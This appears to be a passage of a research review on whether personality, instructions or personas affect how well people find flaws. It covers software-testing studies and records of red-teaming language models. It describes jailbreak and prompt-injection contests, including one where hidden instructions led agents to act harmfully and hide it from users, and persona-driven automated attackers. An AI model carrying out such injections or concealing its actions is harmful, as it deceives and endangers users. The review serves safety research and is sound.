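In *An Empirical Study of the Effects of Personality on Software Testing*, Kanij, Merkel and Grundy gave 48 Australian students a Java program of about a thousand lines that worked out ways to connect a network of towers. It contained 20 known bugs, 13 of which came from other students' attempts at the same assignment. One bug made the program calculate wrong distances for cities with negative coordinates. The students completed a detailed Big Five questionnaire, then compared the program's behaviour with its specification.

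The researchers calculated the number of bugs each student found per minute, the average severity of those bugs, and the quality of the bug reports, measured by how many of eight standard kinds of information a report contained. More conscientious students found bugs slightly faster (a correlation of 0.25), but the bugs were slightly less severe on average (−0.24). More extraverted students wrote poorer reports (−0.27), but extraversion had almost no relation to how fast they found bugs (0.04). The average quality score was only 1.6 out of 8, so a low score may reflect a student's patience for writing reports more than how well they tested.

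Kanij and colleagues describe these correlations as significant, but they used one-tailed tests, which count only results in one direction and so suit researchers who predicted that direction beforehand. They did not state such predictions, and they call the result for extraversion surprising. None of the correlations would be significant in a two-tailed test, even without a correction for testing five traits against several outcomes.

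Their result for extraversion also differs from that of Shoaib, Nadeem and Akbar (2009), who, according to Kanij and colleagues, found that extraverted students did better at exploratory testing. In exploratory testing, testers decide what to try next based on what the program has just done, which resembles red-teaming. But Shoaib and colleagues used the Myers-Briggs questionnaire, and the disagreement could come from the questionnaire, the kind of testing or chance.

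Da Cunha and Greathead (2007) studied code review, in which people read a program to find mistakes. *An Empirical Investigation of Personality Traits of Software Testers* (Kanij, Merkel and Grundy) reports that students classified as intuitive and thinking on the Myers-Briggs did better. Such people supposedly prefer patterns to details and logic to feeling. People who prefer logic may also be better at it, so, as with field independence, the result could reflect ability more than temperament.

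Kanij and colleagues also compared the personalities of 82 software testers with those of 100 other people in software development, mostly programmers and managers. The testers scored higher on conscientiousness, averaging 38.4 on a scale from 10 to 50, compared with 36.2 for the others. The p-value was 0.011, which is slightly too high to be significant after correcting for the five traits tested. The groups did not differ significantly on any other trait, and their scores for openness were almost identical.

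This survey did not measure how well anyone tested software, so it does not establish that conscientious people find more bugs. They may be better at testing, but they may also be more likely to choose the job or stay in it.

### Which findings recur and which reverse

Three of these studies measured all Big Five traits and counted the problems or bugs each person found. The table shows their results. For Töyry's room-booking task, it gives the estimated change in the number of problems found for each additional point on the trait's scale, controlling for the other traits and age.

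| Trait | Liapis and colleagues: problems in high and low group | Töyry: change in problems per point | Kanij and colleagues: correlation with bugs per minute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extraversion | 5.67 and 4.25 | +0.17 | +0.04 |
| Agreeableness | 4.73 and 5.15 | −0.04 | −0.03 |
| Conscientiousness | 4.92 and 5.00 | +0.07 | +0.25 |
| Neuroticism | 4.33 and 5.58 | −0.40 | −0.12 |
| Openness | 4.10 and 5.57 | +0.09 | −0.03 |

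The direction is the same in all three studies for extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. If the directions were random, one or two of the five traits would match across the studies on average, and three or more would match about one time in ten. The figures for agreeableness are also so close to zero that their direction means little.

Neuroticism may have the most consistent link to finding problems. Less neurotic people found more problems in each study, and in Schmidt and colleagues' study they also failed more tasks. But none of these results is significant after correction, and the connection between failing tasks and finding problems is doubtful. The link with extraversion almost disappears among the software testers, who did not have to think aloud, although the studies that compared people at the extremes of the trait make the evidence look stronger at first.

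Conscientiousness was unrelated to the number of problems test users found. Its only positive results come from software testing, where testers have to check a specification point by point. Conscientiousness may help mainly with methodical work, which would explain the difference, but a single correlation of 0.25 is weak evidence for this.

Studies disagree about whether openness helps people find flaws. Liapis and colleagues found that less open people reported more problems, Töyry found no link, and Kanij and colleagues found no link between openness and how quickly people found bugs. In the study of 26 children, however, the more curious ones mentioned more problems, and curiosity is part of openness. That result gives some support for recruiting curious red-teamers, but the adult studies offer no clear evidence that openness helps people find more flaws.

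## What records of human red-teaming show

None of those people were red-teaming a language model, but companies and researchers have kept records of people who were. The largest cover hundreds of participants or more. *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* sorts such exercises by size, from fewer than 100 people to 1,000 or more, and by whether people worked alone or in teams. The records rarely include psychological measures, but they give some idea of how much red-teamers differ and whether the same ones keep succeeding.

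### The crowdworkers of 2022

*Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022) describes an early large record of red-teaming, in which 324 American crowdworkers made 38,961 attacks on Anthropic's models. Anthropic asked workers to get an AI assistant to say harmful or offensive things, but let them choose the topic. After each message, the worker saw two replies and picked the more harmful one. At the end of the conversation, the worker rated the attack from 0 (not successful) to 4 (very successful). Each paid task consisted of five conversations, and workers could do more than one task.

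About 50 workers made roughly 80% of the attacks. That is around 620 attacks each, compared with 28 each for the other 274.

The number of attacks someone made is a poor measure of talent. Most workers received between $7.50 and $9.50 for each completed task, so they earned more per hour by working quickly. Some used a template, asking repeatedly for an insulting term and changing only the target and the first letter, which could produce many attacks with little thought.

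To estimate how effective each worker was, the researchers needed a score that did not depend on volume. They had trained a second model on the workers' choices between pairs of replies, and it scored how harmless each of the assistant's replies was. The lowest score in a conversation became the score for the attack. They then fitted a linear mixed model, which in words is

lowest harmlessness score = average + target model + harmfulness of the plan + recruitment platform + worker + residual

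The term for the target model accounts for its size and safety training. The term for the plan uses a short description that workers wrote before each attack. The worker term then measures a worker's tendency to get worse replies than other workers would get from the same model with an equally harmful plan. A worker with only a few attacks gets an estimate close to the average, so a beginner is unlikely to rank first through luck.

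Ganguli and colleagues found that some workers were particularly effective and others were not. They assigned workers to models at random, so the effective workers did not succeed by choosing the weakest models. But they do not report how much of the variation came from differences between workers, or whether the most prolific workers were also the most effective.

The model also has only one effect per worker, so if one worker was good at eliciting misinformation and another at eliciting insults, that difference ended up in the residual. Requests for advice on violence seemed to succeed more often than attempts to elicit offensive language, so someone who kept asking about violence could look more talented than they were. The term for the plan only partly corrects for this.

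Workers who chose to make hundreds of attacks may also have received slightly better scores, because they had more influence on what the scoring model learned to treat as harmful.

Of the 324 workers, 115 filled in a survey about their age, gender, education and other characteristics. Ganguli and colleagues collected the data anonymously, so they could not connect anyone's answers to their attacks. An anonymous personality questionnaire would have had the same problem. Linked personality answers would have been useful, because 115 people is close to the number needed to detect a true correlation of 0.3 between a trait and general ability, if everyone had made enough attacks for a reliable score.

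The crowdworkers also missed some types of attack. The researchers saw no attacks that asked for malicious code, although the models had learned some Python. Anthropic's staff, testing informally, found successful types of attack that were absent from the released data. This resembles the evaluator effect, but the staff knew more about the models and were not following the crowdworkers' instructions, so no one can tell which difference mattered.

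### Disagreement about what counts as success

Ganguli and colleagues also checked whether people agreed that an attack had succeeded. They took 500 attacks on each of two models and had three reviewers rate each attack on the same scale from 0 to 4. They measured agreement with Fleiss's kappa, a version of kappa for more than two raters.

Kappa was 0.32 for the three reviewers and the original attacker together. It rose to 0.49 when the researchers reduced the scale to success (3 or 4) and failure (anything lower). Leaving out the attacker raised it again, to at most 0.55. The researchers describe this as poor to fair agreement.

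Some of this disagreement would do little harm to a ranking of red-teamers. If a reviewer is too strict about one attack and too lenient about the next, the errors tend to cancel out over hundreds of attacks, but a consistent difference in standards remains. Suppose two workers each make 100 attacks, and reviewers would count 35 of each worker's attacks as successful. One worker reports those 35, while the other also counts 15 borderline cases as successes. Their reported success rates are 35% and 50%, and making more attacks will not close the gap.

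A ranking based on self-ratings therefore reflects both how well red-teamers attack and how generously they judge the replies. Either could be related to personality. For example, an agreeable person might give the model the benefit of the doubt and report fewer flaws than someone else who got the same replies.

The researchers' estimates of effectiveness use the automatic scores, which apply one standard to everyone. That does not fully solve the problem. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) points out that an automatic judge can make more mistakes with some kinds of attack than with others. The success rate one should expect to measure is

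true success rate × share of successes the judge accepts + (1 − true success rate) × share of failures the judge wrongly accepts

Suppose two red-teamers both succeed 35% of the time and the judge accepts 90% of their successes. If it also wrongly accepts 5% of one person's failures and 20% of the other's, their measured success rates will be about 35% and 45%. The judge's error rates could easily differ like this if one of them gets long, evasive replies that look harmful at first glance. Changing the judge may also change the ranking, because one automatic judge may reject a response that another accepts, as *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (2026) notes.

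### How competitions spread success over participants

Competitions usually set more specific goals, which makes success easier to judge. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes a spring 2025 contest in which almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts to get AI agents (models that can use tools such as email) to break their rules. Over 62,000 attempts succeeded. Participants averaged about 900 attempts and 31 successes each, but these averages are a poor guide to the typical participant if a few people made most of the attempts.

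*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) gives more detail about a later contest with 464 participants and 13 models. Participants hid instructions in material that an agent would read, such as an email or a web page. In most scenarios, an attempt succeeded only if the agent carried out a specified harmful action and did not reveal it to the user. A program checked the action and a language model checked the reply. After the organisers removed duplicates, 8,648 of 271,588 attempts (3.2%) had succeeded.

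The top 50 participants made about 88% of the attempts and had about 88% of the successes, averaging about 4,800 attempts and 152 successes each. The other 414 participants averaged 79 attempts and between two and three successes each.

Dziemian and colleagues think that a small number of skilled participants had a disproportionate influence on the results. These participants certainly had that influence, but they may not have been more skilled than the others. The researchers do not say whether the 50 people with the most attempts were also the 50 with the most successes. If they were, their average success rate was the same as everyone else's, and they had more successes because they tried more often.

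Red-teamers with equal success rates could also differ in skill. Attempts succeeded 8.5% of the time against Gemini 2.5 Pro but only 0.5% of the time against Claude Opus 4.5. The organisers had hidden the models' names, but participants could still find out which models were difficult. If the best red-teamers spent more time on those, their success rates would understate their skill. Success may also have led people to keep trying, which would make it partly a cause of the large number of attempts.

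### Whether the same people succeed on different models and tasks

Participants chose which models and scenarios to attack, so the contest was not a crossed design. Most models were each attacked by 130 to 160 people, so the average participant tried roughly four of the thirteen. Dziemian and colleagues do not report each person's success on each model, which would be needed to separate general ability from skill at attacking particular models.

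In a sample of 2,679 successful attacks, a search found five groups of nearly identical attacks that had worked in at least three scenarios. Four of the five groups each came from a single participant. The largest group contained 63 attacks, which between them had worked in 21 scenarios and on nine models.

Success on many tasks is weaker evidence of general ability when the tasks share a weakness. The person behind those 63 attacks may be an excellent all-round red-teamer, as a scoreboard would suggest, or may have succeeded by reusing one good idea. If developers fixed the weakness that idea exploited, the person's advantage might disappear.

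Luck also affected the results. When the researchers repeated the successful attacks on the same models, many failed. Attacks on the Claude and GPT models succeeded again at least 50% of the time, which still leaves much to chance. The contest recorded only one result for each attempt, so a participant with few successes might have had none, or twice as many, with the same attacks on another day.

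*Breaking Guardrails, Facing Walls* (Bozdemir, Bertollo and Burgess, 2025) provides better evidence of consistency. It analyses a ten-day contest in September 2025 with eleven challenges, such as getting a chatbot to reveal private data or give a support ticket the wrong priority. Of 504 registered entrants, 217 solved at least one challenge, 213 solved the easiest, 74 solved the final one, and 72 solved all eleven. The paper refers to entrants as both players and teams, so some of the results may describe groups.

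The researchers report that 73 of the 124 teams with ten or more solutions solved the final challenge, compared with one of the other 93. This comparison is a little unfair because the final challenge counts towards the ten. Counting only the ten earlier challenges removes the overlap. Of the 123 teams that solved all ten, 72 (59%) also solved the final one, compared with two of the other 94.

The published figures also allow a rough estimate of Cronbach's alpha, the measure of reliability that Töyry used. For the number of challenges solved, alpha is at least 0.85. This minimum assumes that the 93 weaker teams all solved the same number, and alpha would be higher if they differed. An alpha of 0.85 for eleven challenges corresponds to a reliability of about 0.34 for one challenge, slightly above the range that Shavelson and colleagues found for single tasks in schools and the military.

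Some teams did much better than others across the whole contest partly because they kept going. The 217 teams left 615 challenges unsolved. They had at most 344 unsuccessful sessions, so they never opened at least 271 of the unsolved challenges. A team that stopped after two days would appear to fail the remaining challenges consistently, whatever its ability. Persistence may be part of someone's personality, but it also depends on whether they have ten days free.

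Giving up early cannot fully explain why some teams did better than others. Of the 94 teams that had missed at least one earlier challenge, 47 opened the final one, and only two of those 47 solved it. The stronger teams must have had more skill, knowledge or patience once they had started.

The result may not extend to very different tasks, because nine of the eleven challenges involved extracting information and many of the same methods worked on several of them. Bozdemir and colleagues also did not give teams a second version of any challenge. Their results are good evidence of a general advantage within one kind of red-teaming, much like the correlation between evaluators' results on Nielsen and Molich's two telephone services.

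### People who test for stereotypes about their own group

Kim, Lim and colleagues (2026) gave red-teamers psychological questionnaires, though none measured the Big Five personality traits. Their study, *Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping*, recruited 20 students and graduates of South Korean universities outside Seoul. Many Koreans look down on these universities, and the participants tried to get chatbots to express that prejudice.

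Each person had 45 minutes and chose which chatbot to attack. Together they made 82 attacks. They judged their own results, counting 52 as successful, 16 as unsuccessful and 14 as ambiguous.

Measures taken after the attacks may reflect the effects of red-teaming rather than predict its results, so the table shows when the researchers took each one. The effect size d is the average change divided by the standard deviation of the individual changes.

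| Measure | When taken | Result | Predictor or consequence? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discomfort about the stereotype | before | ratings from 1 to 4 | possible predictor |
| Satisfaction with one's university | before | smaller rise in distress (correlation −0.45) | possible predictor of distress |
| Distress and negative feelings | before and after | both rose (d about 1.1 and 1.0) | the rise is probably a consequence |
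| Awareness of stigma | before and after | rose (d about 0.7) | first score could be a predictor, the rise probably a consequence |
| Esteem for one's group | before and after | fell (d about 0.5) | first score could be a predictor, the fall probably a consequence |
| Personal self-esteem | before and after | no significant change | first score could be a predictor |
| Frustration and effort | after | more frustration, larger rise in negative feelings (0.54) | could be either |

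The study had no comparison group, so it cannot show how much of the participants' distress came from seeing insults about their own university and how much any hard, unpleasant task would have caused.

Self-esteem is fairly stable over time, so the first self-esteem score is the closest thing in the study to a measure of a personality trait. But Kim and colleagues used it to calculate the change during the session and do not report whether it predicted success. Even if they had, a correlation among 20 people would have to exceed 0.44 to be statistically significant.

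They report a correlation of 0.49 (95% confidence interval about 0.06 to 0.77) between the number of successful attacks and what they call "bias detection sensitivity", but they do not define the term. If it means the discomfort people reported before the session, it could be a predictor of success, but if it comes from what people noticed during the session, it may be little more than another measure of success.

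Even a proper measure of sensitivity would be hard to interpret here, because participants judged their own attacks. A sensitive person may write better attacks or may call more of the replies discriminatory, and either would raise the number of successes. One man, who failed in every attack, was also one of only two participants who had said that the stereotype did not make them uncomfortable at all. In such a small group, one person like this can noticeably affect a correlation.

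The researchers observed that most participants struggled at first, then did much better after their first success. One said she "got the hang of it" as she went along. Participants also reused prompts that had worked, for example by changing the speaker from a job interviewer to a blind date.

Learning is a plausible explanation, but comparing results before and after a first success exaggerates its effect, because every attack before the first success failed by definition. Someone with a constant 63% chance of success, the overall rate in the study, would go from 0% before the first success to an average of 63% afterwards without learning anything. A better test would compare everyone's first attack with their second, third and fourth. If people do improve this quickly, those who happen to succeed early will have more time to benefit, so small differences in luck could lead to much larger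 differences in results.

Some attacks clearly drew on experience. One participant, a private tutor, had heard that parents in certain neighbourhoods wanted tutors only from prestigious universities. He asked a chatbot to imagine such a parent interviewing a tutor and then gossiping about it with a friend. Someone without that experience might not have thought of the scene. But the study included no outsiders, so it cannot show whether they would have found fewer flaws or only different ones.

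### What red-teamers say about their motives and background

Participants in the stereotype study often said they were curious about what a chatbot would say about people like them, and some had joined to learn about the hidden dangers of AI. They also felt that they were protecting others. Curiosity about a particular subject need not come with high openness. Someone might spend hours testing a chatbot for prejudice against their own university and have no interest in testing it for medical errors.

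Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice*, interviewed 22 people who create or use collections of red-team prompts. One became interested after reading Reddit conversations in which users got round ChatGPT's safeguards. Another had entered a competition, a third was checking whether models met the requirements of European law, and a fourth wanted to repair weaknesses as well as find them. One interviewee disliked rewriting prompts because he thought it contributed little technically. He might be a reluctant red-teamer even if he were very curious.

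The researchers think people's training shapes how they approach red-teaming. Twenty of the 22 saw it as exploration and wanted to cover as much as they could of a huge space of possible prompts. The other two, who had worked on language processing, saw it as detecting a known kind of bad content, such as hate speech or self-contradiction. These approaches could lead people to find different flaws. Both people who looked for known kinds of content studied conversations with several turns, but only one of the other 20 did.

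Training is unlikely to be the whole explanation, since at least three of the twenty explorers also gave language processing as their field. Two people are too few to represent a discipline. In interviews, people describe how they understand their work, which may differ from what they do when they attack a model. Alvarado Garcia and colleagues did not compare the interviewees' answers with the flaws those people had found.

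### Volunteers and the missing personality data

All these groups were selected in some way. Alvarado Garcia and colleagues started with the people whose datasets and papers had attracted the most attention, invited 76, and interviewed the 22 who agreed, all of whom had a background in computer science. For the tests in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), Anthropic invited 405 people, most of whom said they had experience jailbreaking language models. Contests attract people who enjoy puzzles or want the prize money.

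Groups like these may vary too little in curiosity or persistence to reveal an effect of either. Comparing red-teamers with the general public would not isolate the effect of these traits, because red-teamers also have more practice. In the stereotype study, the researchers rightly turned away seven applicants with signs of trauma, such as disturbed sleep. This probably excluded some of the most anxious people, so the study could reveal less about neuroticism.

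No published study seems to have measured red-teamers' personality and compared it with the flaws they found, so there is no direct evidence for or against the idea that curious or disagreeable people make better red-teamers. Simulated red-teamers cannot replace such a study. *PersonaTeaming* (2025), which gives language models invented personas, itself warns that these are far from capturing real people's expertise and experience.

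Contest organisers could collect personality data by giving entrants a questionnaire when they register. They would need more than one contest, because in the one with 464 participants, most people had too few successes for a reliable score, and the 50 most active would be too small a group.

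## Experiments that change the instructions or the persona

Those exercises differed in both their testers and their instructions. Anthropic's crowdworkers could pick almost any topic, while contest entrants usually had a specific goal. If testers find many more flaws in one exercise than in another, they may be better testers, or the organisers may have asked for something easier to find.

One way to separate these explanations is to keep the attacker the same and change only the instructions, so that any difference in results beyond chance must come from the instructions. This is hard to do with people, because they remember what worked last time, but a language model can start afresh with each new set of instructions.

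Such an experiment can show that different instructions are enough to make two exercises differ, but it can't rule out that the people matter too. It also can't explain why two people with identical instructions find different flaws, unless they understood the instructions differently.

### What organisers tell red-teamers to do

Feffer and colleagues reviewed 228 red-teaming exercises and methods, 38 that used people and 190 that were automated. They found that instructions varied in thirteen ways. Four concern the text itself: its length, how narrowly it names a subject, whether it gives examples and whether it defines harm. The other nine are the expertise required, the system under attack, the rules of conduct, the tester's role, how success is judged, the format of the findings, the limits on time or attempts, whether everyone works at once, and the incentives.

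Two red-teaming exercises could test the same system for the same kind of harm with almost nothing in common in their instructions. Some exercises gave people half an hour and others two weeks, and pay ranged from $38 for a short session to $2,000 for ten hours of expert work. Instructions for people often set limits, such as a ban on deleting data, while instructions for models often tell them to ignore ethical limits.

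### One attacker and 45 sets of instructions

Feffer and colleagues took the instructions from five exercises with human red-teamers to find out whether the wording matters. One set came from Anthropic's crowdworker study and another from Kim and colleagues' study of prejudice against regional universities. The five sets ranged from 73 to 373 words.

A language model rewrote each text for three areas of harm (physical harm, psychological harm and loss of autonomy) at three levels of detail, producing 45 sets of instructions. For physical harm, the broadest version named only that area, the middle one named loss of life, and the most specific added a request about a particular poison.

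The same model then wrote 100 attack prompts from each set, and an automatic procedure refined them against five target models, for 22,500 attacks in all. Another model scored each response from 1 to 10, and a score of 6 or more counted as a success. The analysis covered 20,812 responses because the rest failed for technical reasons.

| Feature of the instructions | Successful attacks |
|---|---|
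| Broad area of harm | 18.3% |
| Narrower area | 16.1% |
| One specific harm | 17.3% |
| Short | 18.0% |
| Medium length | 14.9% |
| Long | 19.2% |
| With examples | 21.7% |
| Without examples | 14.4% |
| With definitions of harm | 15.1% |
| Without definitions | 18.7% |

The gap was largest for examples, with the odds of success about 65% higher when they were present, before adjusting for other features. Definitions were associated with lower success. Feffer and colleagues suggest that an example gives the attacker a pattern to imitate, while a formal definition may make a refusal more likely.

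Medium-length instructions did worst. The researchers think short ones leave the attacker free to use its existing knowledge and long ones provide useful context, while medium ones restrict it without helping much. When their statistical model controlled for the other features, short instructions also did better than long ones.

The effect of making the instructions more specific depended on the subject. Success fell from 19.2% to 15.3% for loss of autonomy and from 14.6% to 12.5% for physical harm. For psychological harm, it fell from 20.7% to 16.0% and then rose to 22.7%. But each more specific instruction also changed the topic. The narrower version of "loss of autonomy" was about copyright, for example, so a change in success might come from how well the targets protect copyright rather than from the level of detail.

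### Five texts and six targets

Feffer and colleagues assigned the area of harm and the level of detail experimentally, but not the examples or definitions. Two of the five original texts had examples, and only those two had them after rewriting. The researchers acknowledge that those two texts may have done better for some other reason.

Thousands of attacks do not solve this problem, because they all come from the same five texts. There are ten ways to choose two texts out of five, so even if examples made no difference, the two texts with examples would still be the two most successful about one time in ten.

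The researchers repeated the experiment with a stronger, proprietary model as the attacker. When they adjusted for other differences between the five texts, neither examples (p = 0.083) nor definitions (p = 0.18) had a significant effect. Both effects became highly significant when the researchers dropped this adjustment, on the grounds that it overlapped with the two features. But without the adjustment, many attacks based on one text are counted as separate evidence about examples. Length and specificity had significant effects either way.

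Feffer and colleagues conclude that the instructions matter nearly as much as the choice of target model. In their main analysis, a typical change of target (one standard deviation) multiplied the odds of success by 1.31. A typical change in the area of harm multiplied them by 1.24, and a typical change of text multiplied them by 1.16, not counting the effects of examples and definitions.

That comparison holds for five open-weight models that were about equally easy to attack. When the researchers added the proprietary model as a sixth target, a typical change of target multiplied the odds by about 5.7. Instructions still had an effect, but it was much smaller than the effect of switching between a well-defended model and a poorly defended one. Length had been the strongest predictor in the main analysis, but it made no significant difference against the proprietary model alone.

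In the main experiment, the four features of the instructions accounted for about 6% of the variation in whether an attack succeeded. Adding the target, the area of harm and the original text raised this to 10%. The remaining 90% came from differences between individual prompts and from chance, even though there was only one attacker.

### Vague instructions and disagreement

*The evaluator effect* attributes much of the disagreement between usability evaluators to vague goals, procedures and criteria. Feffer and colleagues' results partly fit that explanation because the wording changed what a search found. But they measured how often attacks succeeded, whereas the usability researchers measured whether evaluators agreed. A definition of harm could reduce the number of successful attacks and still make two people's lists of flaws more similar.

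Usability evaluators may also count more things as problems when they have no definition. In the simulation, however, a separate model scored the responses on the same scale regardless of the instructions, so the higher success rate without definitions can't come from the attacker applying a looser standard.

No human took part, and Feffer and colleagues say that simulations can't replace research with people. A person might skim a long text, get bored with the examples or ask the organiser what a rule means. The researchers also cite earlier studies in which people's responses to the framing of a problem varied with their expertise (Silk and colleagues, 2021) and cognitive style (Dew, 2009). If this also holds for red-teamers, the same instructions could help one tester and hinder another.

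### Structured instructions for people

*STAR* (Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues, 2024) gave human red-teamers structured instructions. In January 2024, 225 people held 8,360 conversations with a proprietary language model. For each conversation, a program filled in a template with a rule to make the model break, how aggressively to try, and a use such as looking up information. If the rule was about hate speech or stereotypes, the program also picked a demographic group defined by race, gender or both. The red-teamers chose the topic themselves.

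The researchers wanted to stop people from concentrating on familiar attacks. They compared their conversations with samples from Anthropic's crowdworkers and from a public event at DEF CON, a hacker conference, by sorting all the conversations into 20 clusters by theme. The percentages below are calculated from their counts.

| | STAR | Anthropic | DEF CON |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations in the clusters on gender, racism and demographic hate | 51% | 15% | 7% |
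| Conversations in the three largest clusters | 56% | 52% | 43% |

The instructions clearly steered people towards the intended subjects. Within those subjects, attacks were spread fairly evenly across the groups, except for groups from which the researchers could not recruit enough people, such as Asian men. Weidinger and colleagues also conclude that open-ended instructions do not lead to a broader search than structured ones. But the DEF CON conversations were the most varied when measured by the share in the three largest clusters. Structured instructions seem to have made the search easier to direct, but no broader.

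Even the open-ended exercises may have steered people more than they seem to. Anthropic's instructions to crowdworkers suggested four topics, one of which was asking for help with something illegal. Requests for help with malicious acts formed the largest cluster in the Anthropic sample, at 21% of conversations. Weidinger and colleagues point out that the workers clustered around malicious use even though it was not described as a main target. The workers may have been naturally drawn to the subject, or they may have followed the suggestion.

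This comparison is weaker evidence than an experiment, because the three exercises took place in different years, with different people and models. Weidinger and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest that later researchers vary such features systematically. Feffer and colleagues have since varied instructions this way, but only with an automated attacker.

### Matching people to the groups concerned

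Weidinger and colleagues also tested whether belonging to the group under attack helps red-teamers succeed. They assigned half of the attacks on a group to its members and half to outsiders, and the success rates did not differ significantly. Kim and colleagues' study lacked such a comparison with outsiders, though it concerned universities rather than race and gender. The comparison does not show whether members and outsiders found different flaws.

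Membership did affect how people judged the finished conversations. Annotators from the group concerned said the model had broken the rule in 45% of cases. The figure for outsiders is 30% in the paper's text but 39% in its table. The table's figure is more plausible, because outsiders' rates for the two rules separately are both 41%. The difference between group members and outsiders was significant for hate speech (50% and 41%) but not for stereotypes (44% and 41%).

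Kim and colleagues cite the difference in judgments as evidence that lived experience is a form of expertise. In STAR, however, that experience made people more sensitive judges but not measurably better attackers. Kim and colleagues' participants also had cards suggesting strategies for when they got stuck, so some of the ideas in their attacks may not have come from experience.

Structured instructions did not remove disagreement. Two annotators rated each conversation on a four-point scale, and a third weighed their reasons if the ratings were at least two points apart. Agreement was only 0.50 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. Some annotators thought a fictional story containing stereotypes broke the rule, and others did not. Some blamed the red-teamer for tricking the model. Unlike in the simulation, vague criteria led real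 people to disagree.

More detailed instructions might have drawbacks. Weidinger and colleagues used at most five parameters because people can only keep so much in mind, and they warn that experts may find it harder to use their expertise under such constraints. A company that recruits a chemist for their knowledge could lose some of that benefit by prescribing every detail of the search.

### Giving an automated attacker a persona

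Other researchers have kept the attacker the same but assigned it a persona. In *Persona Teaming*, Deng, Kim and colleagues (2025) started with an existing program that rewrites harmful prompts according to a category of risk and a style of attack. They added a description of a person and told the model to write as that person would.

Two of the fixed personas were red-teaming experts (a political strategist and a "historical revisionist"), and two were ordinary users (a stay-at-home mother and a yoga instructor). In other versions, a model invented new personas to suit each prompt. The first study attacked only GPT-4o, while a longer 2026 study, *PersonaTeaming*, attacked six models, including GPT-4o, and averaged the results.

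| Persona | Success, 2025 | Diversity, 2025 | Success, 2026 | Diversity, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11% | 0.61 | 15% | 0.59 |
| Political strategist | 18% | 0.49 | 21% | 0.55 |
| Historical revisionist | 28% | 0.51 | 26% | 0.58 |
| Stay-at-home mother | 13% | 0.60 | 14% | 0.57 |
| Yoga instructor | 13% | 0.54 | 13% | 0.63 |
| Invented experts | 23% | 0.62 | 22% | 0.63 |
| Invented ordinary users | 15% | 0.67 | 16% | 0.67 |

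Diversity here is a score that rises as the prompts share fewer words. It is a weak measure of whether the attacks exposed different flaws, because two prompts can share no words and still exploit the same weakness.

Both fixed expert personas raised the success rate but made the prompts more alike. Invented expert personas raised it without making the prompts more alike, and invented ordinary-user personas produced the most varied prompts. The two fixed ordinary-user personas did slightly better than no persona in the first study and slightly worse in the second, so there is no sign that they generally help.

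*AutoRed* (2025) takes a similar approach and comes closer to describing temperament. It reports that 49% of the personas behind its most successful prompts had a neutral attitude, 47% a positive one and 2% a negative one. These shares alone don't show that negative personas make poor red-teamers, let alone that negative people do. If only 2% of all the personas had a negative attitude to begin with, those personas would have done as well as the others.

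### Why a persona is not a personality

A persona is text that the attacker model reads before it writes a prompt, so changing the persona from a yoga instructor to a political strategist works like changing the instructions. The model's abilities stay the same, but it starts its search for flaws in a different place.

For example, Deng and colleagues think the historical revisionist did so well because it kept leading the model to a framing that was already known to work and was among the original program's attack styles. A direct instruction to use that framing more often might have had much the same effect, so the persona's success may not mean that people with a revisionist temperament are good at red-teaming.

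The personas also differ in many ways. The expert personas had a profession, a motive and relevant skills, while the ordinary-user personas had details such as age, religion and wealth. *PersonaTeaming* suggests that motives mainly increase success and that everyday circumstances mainly increase variety. This is a reasonable guess, but no condition changed only the motive, and none varied a Big Five trait.

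Even if a researcher did vary a trait, for example by telling a model to be very curious, and the model found more flaws, the result would show how the model responds to the word "curious". The model might write what people generally imagine a curious person would write. To learn whether real curiosity has the same effect, the researcher would still have to measure curiosity in people and give them the same task.

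### Practitioners who wrote their own personas

In the second part of *PersonaTeaming*, 11 people who test AI systems for a living wrote personas for the program to use. Ten of them described themselves in at least one persona, usually with their hobbies and background. All 11 were surprised by the prompts the program wrote from their personas, and said they would not have thought of going in those directions. The program evidently did not search the way they would have, even when the persona described the person who wrote it.

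The participants were also more reluctant to push towards harmful material when they wrote as "I" than when they wrote about a fictional character. One said that writing "I" felt too close: "I kept pulling back". If the form of writing caused this difference, the same person can look cautious or bold depending on how the task is set up, and an organiser could mistake the difference for one of personality. This remains a hypothesis because the study did not assign people to the two forms at random.

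People who made more edits to the program's prompts had more successful attacks (a correlation of 0.79), while those who wrote more personas had fewer (−0.68). One participant made nine edits and succeeded four times. Another wrote the most personas, made three edits and never succeeded.

Each edit gave participants another chance to succeed, and time spent on personas left less time for editing, so this result may not reflect persistence. All the participants also worked by hand first, then with categories of attack and finally with personas, so practice and fatigue could have affected their results in the last session.

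### Stereotyped personas

Both persona studies warn that the invented people can be stereotypes. One of the 11 practitioners said most of the prompts sounded like an outsider describing a group, not like a member of it.

*PersonaTeaming* warns against reading any of its results as evidence that members of some demographic group are effective attackers. Its stated purpose is to check whether a model stays equally safe when the same request comes from different kinds of users. The paper advises describing what a persona does and their circumstances rather than the supposed traits of their group, and having people from the community concerned review personas when the stakes are high. It also recommends reporting the personas that failed to produce harm, so that readers don't mistake the results for a ranking of identities.

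## What studies of output raters add

Red-teaming records rarely allow a fair comparison between people, but a rating study can give everyone the same items. In *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), 100 people each rated the same 150 requests to an AI from 0 (completely benign) to 100 (maximum potential harm).

DICES is closer to red-teaming, because it is a collection of 1,340 conversations in which people tried to provoke a chatbot into unsafe answers. Between 60 and 104 people judged each conversation (Homan, Serapio-García and colleagues, 2023, *Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety*), whereas Ganguli and colleagues had only three reviewers for each attack.

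PRISM lacks this advantage. It contains 68,371 ratings by 1,500 people from 75 countries, but these people wrote their own prompts and rated the replies (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026, *PRISM-X*). Two raters seldom saw the same reply, so a rater's low average could mean that the rater was strict or that the replies were bad.

### General leniency and disagreement about particular items

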